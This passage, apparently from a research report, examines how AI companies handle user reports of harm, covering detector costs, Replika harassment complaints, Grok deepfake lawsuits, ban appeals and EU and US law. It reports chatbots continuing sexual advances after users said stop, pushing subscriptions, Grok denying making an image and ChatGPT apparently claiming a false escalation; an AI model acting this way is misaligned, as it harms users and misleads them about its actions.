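| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 504,000 | 799,000 | 39% | 3,100 |
| Catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.05% | 280,000 | 400,000 | 41% | 1,600 |
| First detector plus a second AI check | 454,000 | 400,000 | 53% | 2,000 |

According to Blackwell, Meta counts 40,000 people in its whole safety and security operation. The first detector would need about half that many reviewers to look for only one kind of problem. The third needs far fewer reviewers but misses 280,000 people. The estimate in the last row is probably too optimistic, because it depends on the two models making unrelated mistakes. Both could easily flag a novelist's chapter about a paranoid man wrongly.

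ChatGPT has grown since OpenAI made its estimate. With Cox's figure of more than 900 million users, the first detector would need nearly 23,000 reviewers. The share of correct flags would stay at 6%, because it depends on the rates, not the number of users. The 0.07% may also be out of date, since OpenAI has changed its models. The estimate also covers *possible* signs, and many of those people would have been unwell even without ChatGPT, so a "correct" flag doesn't necessarily mean that the product harmed anyone.

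### Why a detailed report can be worth more

Suppose the same company receives 10,000 detailed reports of psychological harm a week and half of them are accurate. Both numbers are guesses. Reports take longer to read than flags, so this estimate allows fifteen minutes each instead of five. The company would need about 71 reviewers, and each would find two real cases an hour. A reviewer working through the first detector's flags would find about 0.7. Reviewing flags would find more real cases per hour only if fewer than about 18% of the reports were accurate.

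A report can also contain information that no classifier can detect. Martin can tell the company that he stopped sleeping, that his sister had to talk him out of confronting the neighbours, or which week the chatbot's answers changed. He has also asked for something, so a reviewer who agrees with him knows what to do next, whereas a reviewer who confirms an automated flag still has to decide whether to contact a stranger about his mental health.

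Flags and reports work best together. If half of all reports are accurate, and the detector is 90 times as likely to flag a real case as a false one, then a report about a conversation that the software has also flagged is about 99% likely to be accurate. This again assumes unrelated errors, so the real figure would be lower. Still, as an easy first step, any support desk could check whether the software had already flagged the conversation.

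A busy company might also be tempted to close reports that have no flag, which is riskier. By the same arithmetic, such a report would be only about 9% likely to be accurate, but that figure applies only to the kind of harm the detector looks for. If OpenAI had closed unflagged reports in the months when it wasn't searching for distress, it would have dismissed the reports from which it could have learned something new.

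Reports can't replace automated flags, however. A flag may be the only way anyone at the company finds out about harm to people who still believe the chatbot, and to many children.

### Limits and choices

Scale is a good explanation for the poor handling of automated flags, but it explains much less about user reports. No company will hire 20,000 people to read one category of flag, and most users wouldn't want it to. Few people write detailed complaints, because doing so takes effort. Even with 100,000 reports a week, ten times the number in the example, the company would need about 700 reviewers.

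Reading users' reports would also cost far less than reading every automated flag. If a reviewer costs $100,000 a year, reading every flag from the first detector would cost about $2 billion a year, and reading the 10,000 weekly reports about $7 million. A small start-up with a companion app might be unable to pay even a fraction of that. OpenAI can afford to have hundreds of contractors read chats, so if it leaves detailed reports of harm unread, that is mostly a choice about priorities.

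According to Cox, the contractors' work includes making ChatGPT less sycophantic, which might protect more people than answering Martin would. Rating replies also takes different skills from dealing with someone in distress, so OpenAI couldn't simply move people from one job to the other. These are reasonable defences of the company's choice, but they support doing both jobs, since Martin's transcripts are examples of the behaviour the contractors are trying to correct.

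Privacy is a stronger reason for caution about flags. OpenAI has said it plans to encrypt messages so that even it can't read them, and to use fully automated systems to detect safety problems. Only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life or plans to harm others, might then reach a small team of vetted reviewers. Many users would hate it if a company had people read their chats whenever its software suspected mental illness. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

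But privacy is a poor reason to ignore someone who has sent in his own transcripts and asked for a person to look at them. Even if chats are encrypted, a user could still choose to share a copy. A report from someone else is harder to handle. If Martin's sister writes in, the company can't open his chats just because she asks, and it can't tell her what is in them. It could still read what she has written and check whether his account needs attention.

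False and malicious reports are a serious problem on social media, where people can use the report button to get someone they dislike banned. Most reports about a chatbot accuse the product, so people have less to gain from lying, although some will exaggerate to get a refund or prepare a lawsuit. The company can also often check a report against its logs. The risk is greater when a report accuses another user, for instance of making a sexual deepfake, because a careless reviewer could ban an innocent person.

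Blackwell ran design workshops with 33 people who work on content moderation in technology companies and civil society, from part-time moderators to corporate vice presidents. They broadly agreed that good moderation should, among other things, take context into account and be open to scrutiny. Blackwell concludes that companies fail to provide it partly because they operate at global scale, but also because of chronic underinvestment in safety and exploitative working conditions. She attributes these problems to companies putting new technology and rapid growth ahead of users' safety.

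Moderation professionals have an obvious interest in thinking that their field needs more money, 33 volunteers can't represent the industry, and all of this is about social media. But these people know how the work is done, and non-disclosure agreements keep many of their colleagues from talking about it. Blackwell also gives an example that is hard to explain by scale. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, he halved its workforce, cutting nearly a third of the trust and safety team, though the number of reports presumably didn't fall by that much.

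AI companies are growing at least as fast as social networks did, so the same pressures probably apply to them. Incentives also affect which cases get attention. A company that fails to report a future school shooter faces headlines and perhaps a lawsuit, while a man who slowly comes to distrust his neighbours rarely makes the news. So it makes sense for a company to assign its scarce reviewers to violence first, especially since lives may depend on it, but leaving other reports unread for years while the company grows is harder to justify.

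Outsiders could judge this better if companies published how many user reports they receive, how many a person reads and how long that takes. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, with updates every six months. It has promised to include anonymised examples and relevant data. But the report is about preventing violence, so it may not cover cases like Martin's.

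## What companies reply, and what the reply does to harm and trust

People who report harm to a company rarely learn how it sorted their message and see only the reply, if one comes. Companies respond in roughly six ways: they say nothing, send generic text, deny that anything went wrong, blame the person complaining, punish that person, or acknowledge the harm and act on it.

The table gives an AI example of each. Two come from a lawsuit over sexual images that the chatbot Grok made of Ashley St. Clair, a writer. She sued Grok's developer, xAI, in January 2026, after reporting the images to X, the social network that Grok is built into.

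| Reply | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | OpenAI left 19 of 20 test reports unanswered for two weeks | A campaign group's test |
| Generic text | OpenAI sent Allan Brooks instructions for managing ChatGPT's memory | Published emails |
| Denial | X told St. Clair that the images broke no rules | Her lawsuit |
| Blame | A Replika moderator suggested that a user had tried to defeat the chatbot's safeguards | An interview with the user |
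| Punishment | X removed St. Clair's paid subscription and verification badge | Her lawsuit |
| Acknowledgement with action | Replika restricted its chatbots' sexual features (a partial example) | A study of app reviews |

The last row is the weakest. Replika changed its product, but there is no sign that it told the people who complained that they were right. Brooks received an acknowledgement, but no known action followed.

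Silence and generic text fall under item 5 of the betrayal checklist (inadequate responses), denial under item 8, and punishment under item 9. The checklist has no separate item for blame, which is a gap for AI products.

### Companion apps

The best evidence that companies blame users comes from the 20 interviews by Eom and colleagues. One participant got a "wall of legalese" from a Replika moderator, who suggested that the participant had probably tried to "jailbreak" the chatbot, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards. Another watched the lead developer of a companion app answer people who brought problems to a forum. He told them they must have said something the AI had picked up on, or asked whether they were sure they "didn't want this".

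The second participant had a similar problem with a companion that had an unwanted sexual fetish. They contacted the support desk and tried every fix they could find on Reddit, then deleted the companion after two or three weeks.

Even when the developer was right about the cause, he hadn't answered the complaint. These users wanted the behaviour to stop, and only the company could explain why it continued after they objected, no matter who started it.

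Only a few of the 20 participants described reporting anything, and all of them came from Reddit and gave only their own side. Eom and colleagues may also have heard little about complaints that a company fixed quickly, since people have less to say about those. The interviews are decent evidence that some users are met with deflection, blame or silence, but they can't show how many are.

A much larger study covers the complaints but contains little about the replies. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, collected 154,315 Google Play reviews of Replika written between 2017 and 2023. They used software to select the negative reviews, then an OpenAI model to find complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot. They checked the model's selections by hand and removed 240 mistakes, which left 800 reviews.

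In 177 of these, users complained that the chatbot continued unwanted sexual behaviour, often after they had told it "no" or "stop". In 85, the app's own controls had failed. Some users had repeatedly downvoted the messages. One had set the chatbot to act as a brother so that it wouldn't flirt, but it still did.

A downvote is a small report of harm, and the only reply these users could see was the chatbot's next message. When that was another sexual advance, the button was worse than useless, because it had given them what Namvarpour and colleagues call an illusion of control.

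Replika also had a financial reason to ignore complaints. In 93 reviews, users said the chatbot made sexual or romantic advances that led to an offer of a paid subscription, for example by sending a blurred photo that they would have to pay to see. One reviewer accused the company of using sex to sell the app and then denying it.

The 800 reviews are probably an undercount. To save money, Namvarpour and colleagues left out reviews of more than 68 tokens (about 50 words), which would have included the most detailed complaints. They also didn't check by hand most of the reviews the model had rejected. Even so, harassment was never a common subject, coming up in about 3% of reviews at its peak in December 2022.

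In early 2023, Italy's data protection authority barred Replika from using Italians' personal data, citing risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people. The company then restricted erotic role-play, and complaints of harassment fell sharply. This suggests the company could have dealt with much of the problem earlier. Users had been complaining in reviews since 2017, but it acted only when a regulator and the press got involved.

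Some of the fall may be an artefact of how Namvarpour and colleagues measured harassment complaints, which was as a share of all reviews. Users upset at losing erotic role-play may have posted many reviews of their own, which would lower that share even if the number of harassment complaints stayed the same.

### Grok and X

In late December 2025, X let all its users edit pictures with Grok. They could reply to a woman's photo, tag Grok and ask it to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. In nine days it posted more than 4.4 million images, according to the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) that a woman filed against xAI as "Jane Doe". She cites a *New York Times* estimate that at least 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women.

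If one image in a hundred had led to a report, X would have received about 2,000 reports a day, more than any support desk could have handled. Stopping Grok from making the images was the reply that would have helped the most people.

Three women have described in lawsuits what happened when they reported fake images of themselves. One of them is St. Clair, whose fakes included an altered photo of her at fourteen. According to Newsday, she says X first told her that the images didn't violate its policies, then promised not to let anyone use or alter images of her without her consent. She alleges that X then retaliated by removing her subscription and badge and stopping her from earning money from her account, which had a million followers, while more fakes appeared.

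Doe, who lives in South Carolina, posted a photo of herself in early January and the next day found an altered version showing her in a bikini. According to ClassAction.org's *Grok Lawsuit Alleges xAI has Intentionally Capitalized on Sexually Explicit, Non-Consensual AI Deepfakes*, X's support team refused to take it down. She then complained to Grok, which denied having made the image and agreed only that the situation was "shitty". Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* reports that the fake stayed up for three days and that Doe missed work while she tried to get it removed.

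Grok probably had no more basis for its denial than ChatGPT had for claiming to have escalated Brooks's case. Chatbots can also falsely confess. Some of the Replika reviewers wrote that their chatbot had said it was watching them through the camera, and one believed that the company's staff had admitted to spying. But Grok had posted the fakes from its own account, so Doe could reasonably have taken its answer as a denial by whoever was responsible.

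The third woman, Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of the website MuslimGirl, alleges that Grok made pictures of her in lingerie and with her hijab removed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), her complaint says that after she reported the images, X hid them from her but not from anyone else. By 20 March, X had hidden or removed more of them, but some were still public.

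The hiding may have an innocent explanation, since social networks often hide a post from the person who reported it to spare them from seeing it again. That works well for an insult, but a woman who reports a sexual fake of herself may think it has been removed, and she can no longer check.

The companies have mostly answered in public. When the Associated Press asked xAI about St. Clair's lawsuit, it replied only "Legacy Media Lies". Elon Musk, who controls both companies, wrote in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok, according to CyberScoop. Most of the complaints concerned adults or children in revealing clothes, so his statement could be true without addressing them.

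X also limited image requests on the platform to paying subscribers on 8 January. A week later it announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing where that was illegal, and added that it would immediately remove non-consensual nudity.

Doe's lawyers write that requests "did not slow down" after the first change, and cite an estimate that Grok was still making 1,500 such images an hour. But Al-Khatahtbeh's complaint cites a count of about 6,700 an hour a few days earlier. If the two figures measure roughly the same thing, the change cut the number by about three-quarters. The change was still a strange reply to the women in the pictures, because Grok sent people who asked for such images a link to a subscription page.

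The attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia sued Musk's companies in November 2026. According to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), Virginia alleges that X's January statements about its fixes were "false, deceptive or misleading" because people could still make the sexual images in Grok's separate app and on its website. If so, X acknowledged the problem but did not fully act on it.

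X replied that the people who made sexual images of minors had deliberately broken its terms and worked to get around its safeguards, and that it had "acted promptly" to tighten those safeguards. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports this statement and notes that in July xAI sued one of its own users over such material. X is blaming the people who requested the images rather than those who complained. It is partly right, and many victims would like to see the culprits punished, but this doesn't explain why its support team would tell a woman that a sexual fake of her was within the rules.

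None of the three women has proved her allegations, and people whose images X removed within an hour had less reason to sue. St. Clair is also the mother of one of Musk's children, so X may not treat strangers the way it treated her. Still, Doe and Al-Khatahtbeh have no known connection to Musk, and all three women say they reported an image and found that it, or others like it, stayed up.

### Can a form letter be DARVO?

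Freyd introduced the term DARVO in the 1990s to describe how some people respond when accused of wrongdoing, particularly a sexual offence. They *deny* it, *attack* the accuser's honesty or character, and *reverse victim and offender* by presenting themselves as the one wronged. A man accused of harassment might insist that nothing happened, call the woman unstable, and complain that she is ruining his life.

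Research on individuals suggests that perpetrators can discredit victims by denying the abuse, attacking the victim, and claiming to be the real victim. In *Deny, Attack, and Reverse Victim and Offender (DARVO)*, Harsey and Freyd (2020) had students read about abuse. Those who also read a DARVO response from the perpetrator found the victim less believable and held her more responsible. An institution can respond the same way with more power, because it can discipline or sue the person as well as insult them.

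An ordinary form letter isn't DARVO. Martin's help page neither denied that the chatbot had behaved badly nor attacked him. A notice that an image "does not violate our policies" is a denial, which is only the first of DARVO's three steps. Calling every unhelpful email DARVO would make real cases harder to recognise.

A letter accusing the user is different. A company that writes "You probably tried to jailbreak it" denies that its product was at fault and questions the user's honesty. It also hints that the roles are reversed and the company is the injured party, since jailbreaking usually breaks its terms. A company could put that sentence in a template and send it to thousands of people without anyone intending to intimidate them. I would count the template as DARVO if the company sends it without checking the logs, because what matters to recipients is what they are accused of. If the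 company has checked and the user did jailbreak the chatbot, the accusation is true.

St. Clair's case comes closest to the full pattern. X denied a violation and allegedly took away her privileges. Then, on the day her lawsuit became public, xAI countersued her for money in Texas, arguing that its user agreement required her to bring any lawsuit there. Her lawyer said she had never seen a defendant do this. St. Clair told Fortune (2026) that the countersuit was "ridiculous" because she was suing over images made of her without her consent, not over her own use of the platform.

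However, the steps came from a support desk, whoever manages subscriptions, and a team of lawyers, across two companies, and nobody has shown that they were coordinated. A dispute over which court should hear a case is also a much narrower grievance than a claim that she had lied. Taken together, the responses can reasonably be described as something like DARVO from her perspective, even if nobody planned it.

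### How a reply could add to the harm

None of these studies or lawsuits measures how much distress an AI company's reply adds. A bad reply could plausibly cause more harm in several ways, some with better evidence than others.

A company's reply can lead users to blame themselves. A user whose AI companion turns sexual can't see why it did so, and if the developer suggests that they must have wanted it, they have no way to prove otherwise. In *Perpetrator Responses to Victim Confrontation*, Harsey, Zurbriggen and Freyd (2017) surveyed 138 students who had confronted someone over a wrong. Those who had met with more DARVO blamed themselves more. This is a correlation, and it comes from confrontations between individuals. I expect a stranger's email to have less effect than a denial from someone close, but perhaps not on a user who already half suspects they were at fault.

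A bad reply can also leave people feeling they have no control over what happens next. St. Clair said she felt the nightmare would never stop as long as Grok went on making images of her. Qiwei and colleagues found that delays on older platforms had a similar effect. The participant whose photo stayed on Tumblr for two weeks remembered thinking, "this is my life forever now". She wanted platforms to take images down before reviewing them, which would protect people like her but also lead to some wrongful removals.

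The most direct evidence of harm from reporting concerns repeated exposure to the images. One of Qiwei and colleagues' participants had to find stolen nude photos on an abusive website, take screenshots and send them to Google to report them. The sites kept reposting the photos, so the participant filled in the form four to six times, every two or three days, and said that having to look at the pictures again was traumatising. St. Clair said she would never get the images out of her head, including those of other women and of people's children.

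Each unhelpful reply makes this worse if the person has to assemble the evidence again, as Brooks did. Martin would have to reread the conversations that persuaded him his neighbours were watching. Besides being upsetting, this could revive his belief.

The last route is isolation, which for companion users begins before they write to anyone. One participant in Eom and colleagues' study posted a screenshot of a chat with her companion and deleted it within two hours because of harassment, which she said included death threats and rape threats. Another, a therapist, was called "double-crazy" by their own support group. People in this position can't easily ask a friend whether a chatbot's behaviour was normal, so the company's opinion carries more weight. If its developers also delete complaints from the forum, users lose the place where they might have found others with the same problem.

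The women Grok depicted are isolated in a different way. Police advised Al-Khatahtbeh to make her X account private, which may have been sensible but is a real loss for someone who runs a media business. However, when Qiwei and colleagues showed their participants a draft of the article, several said that reading about similar experiences had been healing because they felt less alone.

A kinder email would address only some of these routes. A warm apology might reduce self-blame, but it would not help a woman whose picture is still online.

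### Explanations and trust

There is better evidence on whether explaining a decision changes what people think and do, but it comes from content moderation on social media. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators removed their posts. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% didn't understand the reason for it. People who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again.

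In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) studied user behaviour in 32 million Reddit posts. Users who received explanations for why their posts were removed were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

Neither study was an experiment. Moderators choose when to explain, and they may do so more often in well-run communities, or for users who seem to have made an honest mistake. Those users would probably have behaved better anyway.

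In *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2024) found that users in two large Reddit communities who had seen moderators explain a removal to someone else later posted more than similar users who hadn't. If explanations can encourage bystanders, public dismissals may well have the opposite effect. The companion user who watched a developer blame people on a forum learned what to expect before getting their own reply.

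A company should be careful about applying these results to reports of harm. A moderator thought the Reddit users had broken a rule, and the explanation taught them how to avoid doing it again. Martin has broken no rule, and while an explanation might tell him why the chatbot agreed with him, he would also want to know what the company was going to do about it. The finding about bots concerns whether people followed the rules afterwards, so it doesn't show that someone reporting a sexual fake would be content with an automated reply.

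Qiwei and colleagues' interviews suggest that people who report harm care a good deal about how companies reply. After Instagram suspended their impersonator for only three days, one participant said it didn't feel as if there was a human on the other side. The participant would rather have been told that a platform wasn't going to act, and why, than be left waiting. That preference is partly practical, because someone who knows that one company won't help can go to another, or to a lawyer.

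But giving a reason can also make things worse. Instagram told another participant that an account that was using her nude photo as its profile picture and sending her slurs didn't violate its terms. She took this explanation as proof that the terms were wrong. Probably no wording could have made the decision seem fair to her.

In the clinic experiment by Richie and colleagues, a promise to change practices worked about as well as the doctor's apology, but the students couldn't find out whether the clinic kept its promise. St. Clair learned that the company had broken its promise. A broken promise may reduce trust in a company more than an honest refusal would, though nobody seems to have tested this with an AI company.

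Lost trust also affects what people report later. One participant in Qiwei and colleagues' study expected little help with intimate images because Facebook had handled their reports of phishing scams badly and Instagram had left up racist comments they had reported. A careless answer to a minor complaint can therefore discourage someone from reporting a serious one. A company that counted only the reports it received could mistake the resulting drop for an improvement.

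## When the company says no: appeals, regulators and the law

Someone who gets a careless answer can sometimes ask the company, or someone with power over it, for another decision. But at OpenAI and Anthropic, the standard appeal is for users the company has warned, restricted or banned. Martin only had his ticket closed, so he has no penalty to appeal and would have to write to support again.

### Appealing a ban

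A banned ChatGPT user can appeal through a link in OpenAI's notice or through a web form. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), the company "may notify" users of its reasons and "may reassess" its decision if they object. It sets no deadline. On a help page about deactivated accounts, OpenAI promises only to respond "as promptly as possible".

Anthropic sends users' appeals to its Safeguards team, which also runs the systems that enforce the rules. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* sets no deadline either, and warns of slow replies because of a recent launch. But banned Claude users can usually still log in and export their conversations, which makes a wrongful ban less damaging for someone who has confided in Claude for years.

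In June 2026, OpenAI announced on its status page that an issue had caused it to suspend some accounts incorrectly and that it was restoring them. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) dates the incident to 5 June and reports that it lasted under three hours.

In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, rvarella described getting a ban email that day and then an automated rejection of the appeal. A support agent suggested appealing again, but rvarella replied that the system wouldn't allow it. The agent then wrote that the outcome stood, that OpenAI couldn't "provide any additional information regarding the enforcement decision", and that rvarella could request the data through a privacy portal. rvarella had asked how to disprove an accusation without understanding it, and never got an answer.

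Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was right to ban rvarella. OpenAI has a reason to hide its detection methods, since a fraudster who learns what gave him away will avoid it next time, but it could still have explained what rvarella had supposedly done.

More users complained of wrongful bans later that month. In *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, OpenAI apologized to one customer for having "incorrectly deactivated" their account and restored it, but without the paid subscription. Another customer said that a bot had rejected their appeal within ten minutes. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, OpenAI's support suggested that the company might have processed one user's appeal before rolling out the fix for a mass suspension. If so, OpenAI may have decided the appeal using the same faulty information it had used for the ban.

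Legal scholars distinguish between *inquisitorial* systems, in which the judge gathers the evidence, and *adversarial* ones, in which the two sides do. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with five moderators and seven users of the chat platform Discord, and finds that its communities mostly handle reports in the inquisitorial way. The paper cites earlier research suggesting that people tend to see adversarial systems as fairer, while inquisitorial ones put more weight on finding the truth.

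A ban appeal at an AI company is highly inquisitorial because the company makes the accusation, holds the logs and judges the appeal. The user can write a statement, which should satisfy the advice to give people a voice, but it is little use if they don't know what they are accused of. Wang and colleagues warn that letting users control the evidence invites forged conversations, but that is less of a danger here because the company can check its own records.

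Redesigning the appeal form may not make people feel better treated. In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) describe an online experiment that compared several ways of appealing a social media platform's moderation decisions with having no appeal at all. None of the designs made the decision seem fairer or the system more accountable or trustworthy, and none made people feel more in control. Participants used their appeals to object to the decision, to automated moderation and to inconsistency across the system.

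This is a useful warning against expecting a text box to restore trust. But the experiment measured what people thought of the process, not whether appeals corrected mistakes. rvarella would presumably have cared more about whether the appeal succeeded than about how pleasant the form was.

### What a reversal rate can show

Anthropic regularly publishes how many accounts it bans and how many appeals succeed. It reports banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The earlier rows of the table come from its reports for late 2024, early 2025 and late 2025, except for the number of bans in late 2025, which comes from *Public Data. Public Sources* by the campaign site No AI Lockout. A dash means no figure.

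| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | – | – |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, but reversals rose about twenty-five-fold. Anthropic's software may have started making more mistakes, its reviewers may have become more careful, or the company may have reversed one large batch of wrongful bans, as OpenAI did. The totals don't show which explanation is right, and they combine people banned for dangerous requests with people banned for opening an account in an unsupported country.

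These figures also can't show how many of the 11.4 million bans were wrong. If Anthropic reversed every mistaken ban, the number is 42,000, or about 0.4%. If people who didn't appeal were as likely to have been wrongly banned as people who did, it is about 1.2 million. The second figure is probably too high, because spammers and people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. But it isn't a firm upper limit, since reviewers can wrongly reject an appeal.

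The reversal rate is a poor measure of accuracy. Consider two hypothetical companies that each ban 100,000 people and reverse 10% of the bans that are appealed. The careful company bans 1,000 people wrongly. Half of them appeal, along with 4,500 guilty people, and reviewers reinstate only the 500 innocent people. The careless company bans 20,000 people wrongly, but its appeal form is so hard to find that only 3,000 of them appeal, along with 1,000 guilty people. Its reviewers skim the 4,000 appeals and reinstate 400 people. The careful company leaves 500 innocent people banned, while the careless one leaves at least 19,600.

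A better measure would come from a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed, with reviewers who don't know the original decision.

OpenAI is harder to assess because it publishes no comparable table, according to No AI Lockout. It does publish spreadsheets on content moderation in the EU, but OpenAI explains that these count warnings as suspensions and can count several actions against one piece of content. Comparing these totals with Anthropic's bans would therefore be misleading.

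Social media companies reverse their decisions far more often. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up the reports that very large platforms filed in the EU for the second half of 2025. Of the 45.3 million internal complaints with disclosed outcomes, 39.1% led the platform to fully or partly reverse its decision. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. YouTube's rate may be low because its moderators are unusually accurate or because its reviewers are unusually reluctant to reverse decisions. Most of these complaints concern posts and products, so the rates aren't a benchmark for chatbot bans.

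### When the safeguard does the harm

Some users object to a company's caution even though they haven't lost their account. A participant in Eom and colleagues' study was talking to ChatGPT when it moved the conversation into what the participant called "the safety system". The tone of the replies changed and a blue badge appeared at the bottom. "I felt stigmatized just for having a feeling," the participant said, adding that it felt like being punished and losing control of something they had paid for.

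One participant filed a complaint with OpenAI under the Americans with Disabilities Act, a US law against disability discrimination. OpenAI hadn't answered after more than a month. The participant used the term "digital redlining" to describe how users who raise sensitive subjects seem to get an increasingly restricted product. Another participant said filters had interrupted harmless conversations about female sexual health.

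An ordinary appeal doesn't suit a complaint about a change of tone in the middle of a conversation. OpenAI lists warnings, account restrictions and limits on sharing among its enforcement actions, but not changes of tone. By the time the user complains, the conversation is over and there is nothing to restore. The user might reasonably want an explanation of what triggered the change and a way to report that it was a mistake.

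OpenAI does have good reasons to intervene. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them. In about one in three cases where someone told the chatbot they were thinking of violence, its reply egged them on. A company that loosened a safeguard whenever someone complained about it would probably hurt people like these.

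A safeguard can be justified and still be unpleasant. One participant in Eom and colleagues' study preferred Gemini's fixed disclaimers, which gave medical and legal warnings without changing how the chatbot spoke. A fixed disclaimer might be enough for someone who has only mentioned feeling sad, but it would be too weak for someone in immediate danger.

The disability law may not help much either. A user can sue under it or complain to the US Department of Justice, but courts disagree about how far it covers businesses that exist only online.

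### European law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest to giving people a right to an answer, but the duties depend on the kind of service. A *hosting service* stores material for its users, and an *online platform* also shows that material to the public. All hosting services must handle notices and give reasons for their decisions, but only online platforms must run a complaints system and deal with outside dispute bodies, according to EMR (2022), a German institute for media law. The smallest companies are exempt from the platform rules.

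Suppose a woman in Lyon tells a social network that a post contains an illegal image of her. The network must confirm that it received her notice and then tell her what it decided. If it leaves the image up, she has at least six months to complain. The network must then send her a reasoned decision and tell her about outside options, according to the text of the law in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. It can't leave that decision entirely to software. If she is still unhappy, she can take the dispute to a certified independent body. According to Prighter's text, people who sent a notice have this right, as do people whose posts were removed.

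A network that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. But the network doesn't have to follow the outside body's decision.

Few users take a dispute to an outside body. Maynard counted about one such dispute for every 3,000 internal complaints that very large platforms decided. Of the 7,770 disputes that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform. The people who persist probably have stronger cases than most.

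Some of those wins may also reflect missing evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, received 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, about half of them within its remit, according to RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body*. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) says that in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts, platforms were unable or unwilling to hand over the content the centre needed. The centre can then decide for the user by default, but this doesn't establish that the suspension was wrong.

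ChatGPT fits awkwardly into this scheme. Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, the first time an AI chatbot had received that designation. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI puts the average for ChatGPT's search feature at 185.6 million for the six months to September.

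The designation brings new duties from January 2027. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks, including those to minors and to users' mental well-being, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) lists further duties, including yearly independent audits, data access for researchers and public reports twice a year. These could reveal a great deal about how OpenAI handles complaints in general, but none obliges it to answer an individual.

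The search-engine label doesn't settle whether ChatGPT is also a hosting service. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) points out that the law leaves search engines outside its three main categories of service, one of which is hosting. The definition of hosting covers information that users provide, but ChatGPT generates its own replies. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, add that the designation rests on search and that the status of the chat function remains open. They think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess.

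OpenAI already acts as though some of the individual rights apply. Its EU report for 2025 covers ChatGPT, the store for customised chatbots, the video generator Sora and the developer forum. In it, OpenAI counts notices from users and says they can challenge "certain moderation decisions". Anthropic takes a narrower view of its own service, accepting in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that only some aspects of Claude.ai are within the law's scope. It also reports that its number of EU users is well below the threshold for the extra duties.

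The EU's AI Act works differently because it covers what the AI system itself does. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation* notes that OpenAI already has duties under the Act as a developer of general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health, to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives developers ten days to report a death and fifteen to report serious harm to health, including mental health. The maximum fine under the Act is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

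A separate duty to report incidents covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Ordinary chatbots usually aren't included. Under the EU's revised timetable, the duty starts for most high-risk systems in December 2027 instead of August 2026. Under either duty, the company reports to a regulator, and the person it harmed may never find out.

### American law

Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has given platforms 48 hours to remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated fakes. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies, although Qiwei and colleagues note that the Act doesn't define "reasonable". The FTC can seek more than $50,000 per violation.

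The Act mainly covers services where users post material, so the classmate from earlier sections could use it to get a fake image of her removed from a social network, but probably not to stop an image generator from producing new ones. It also requires the platform to remove the picture, but not to write to her. That is the right priority for her, since most people in her position would rather have the picture removed than receive a thoughtful reply.

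California has one law on companion chatbots and another on frontier AI, the most capable models. The companion law, SB 243, requires operators to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their losses or $1,000 per violation. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a Virginia legislative commission, notes that many supporters withdrew their endorsement after changes the industry had asked for, and that the exemptions may exclude mainstream chatbots.

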